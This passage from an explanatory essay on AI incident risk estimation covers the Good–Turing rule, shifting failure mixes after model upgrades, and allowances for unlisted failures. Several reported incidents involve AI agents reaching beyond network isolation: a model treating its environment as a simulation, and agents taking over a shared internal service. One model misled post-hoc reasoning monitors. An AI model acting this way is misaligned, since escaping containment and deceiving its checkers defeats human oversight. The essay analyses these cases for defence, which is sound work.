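The attack should have alarmed the company, but counting it more than once has made the company's list look almost complete. The company should count it once. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of incident the company can detect, because undetected failures never enter the log.

### Why changing models break the rule

The Good–Turing rule works if the next incident comes from the same mixture of failures as the earlier ones. A new model changes the mixture. Suppose that a quarter of the incidents after an upgrade involve abilities that the old model lacked, and that all of these are of new kinds. If the old estimate still holds for the rest, the share of new kinds is

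0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 36%

The log from the old model could not have revealed this, because those failures had no chance of happening then.

Repairs also change the mix of incidents. Suppose the company expects 40 incidents next year, 34 of familiar kinds and 6 of new kinds. If it fixes the causes of half the familiar ones, 17 of those remain, and the share of new kinds rises from 15 percent to 26 percent (6 of 23). The share has risen even though the system is safer, so the company should track the number of new kinds of incident as well as their share.

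The company can check whether the rule has been working by putting the 40 incidents in date order and applying the rule to the first 20. If 3 of those were each the only one of their kind, the company should have expected about 3 of the next 20, or slightly fewer, to be of a new kind. If 8 were, the mix of incidents has probably changed, and 15 percent is likely to be too low for the next year as well. After a major upgrade, it is safest to start a new count and treat the old estimate as a minimum.

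### What each method can do about unlisted failures

A pessimistic test can protect against a failure nobody has described if it assumes that a safeguard has failed, whatever the reason. Anthropic's test environments depended on their settings to keep the model off the internet. An analyst applying the single failure criterion would have assumed that the settings were wrong and found little else to keep the model offline, without needing to predict how it would reason about simulations. In OpenAI's case, the analyst would have assumed that agents had taken over the internal service they shared, and asked what else would keep them from reaching the outside world. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for its riskier work.

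This protection covers only the boundary that the analyst chose to test. A second network barrier does not stop an agent from misleading the people or software checking its work. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. An analyst would have been wrong to count the model's judgement and the later review as independent safeguards.

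A best estimate cannot include a scenario missing from the risk model, but comparing the estimate with reported incidents can show that something is missing. If the coding company's model predicts at most 2.5 successful break-ins a year and suppliers report 9, either a number in the model is wrong or the model omits a route that attackers are using.

The company can also add an allowance for what it has not listed. If the 2.5 break-ins a year are only the familiar 85 percent, the total is

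2.5 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 2.9

The extra 0.4 a year could still account for large losses, because the Good–Turing rule does not estimate severity. The familiar break-ins cost $119,800 each on average, or about $300,000 a year. If the unfamiliar ones cost ten times as much each, they would add more than $500,000 a year, and most of the company's expected losses would come from failures that it cannot yet identify. The factor of ten is a guess, and no incident log can provide a better estimate until such a failure has happened. The allowance can justify spending on general protection, such as a second barrier or a faster way to stop every agent, but it is too uncertain to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.
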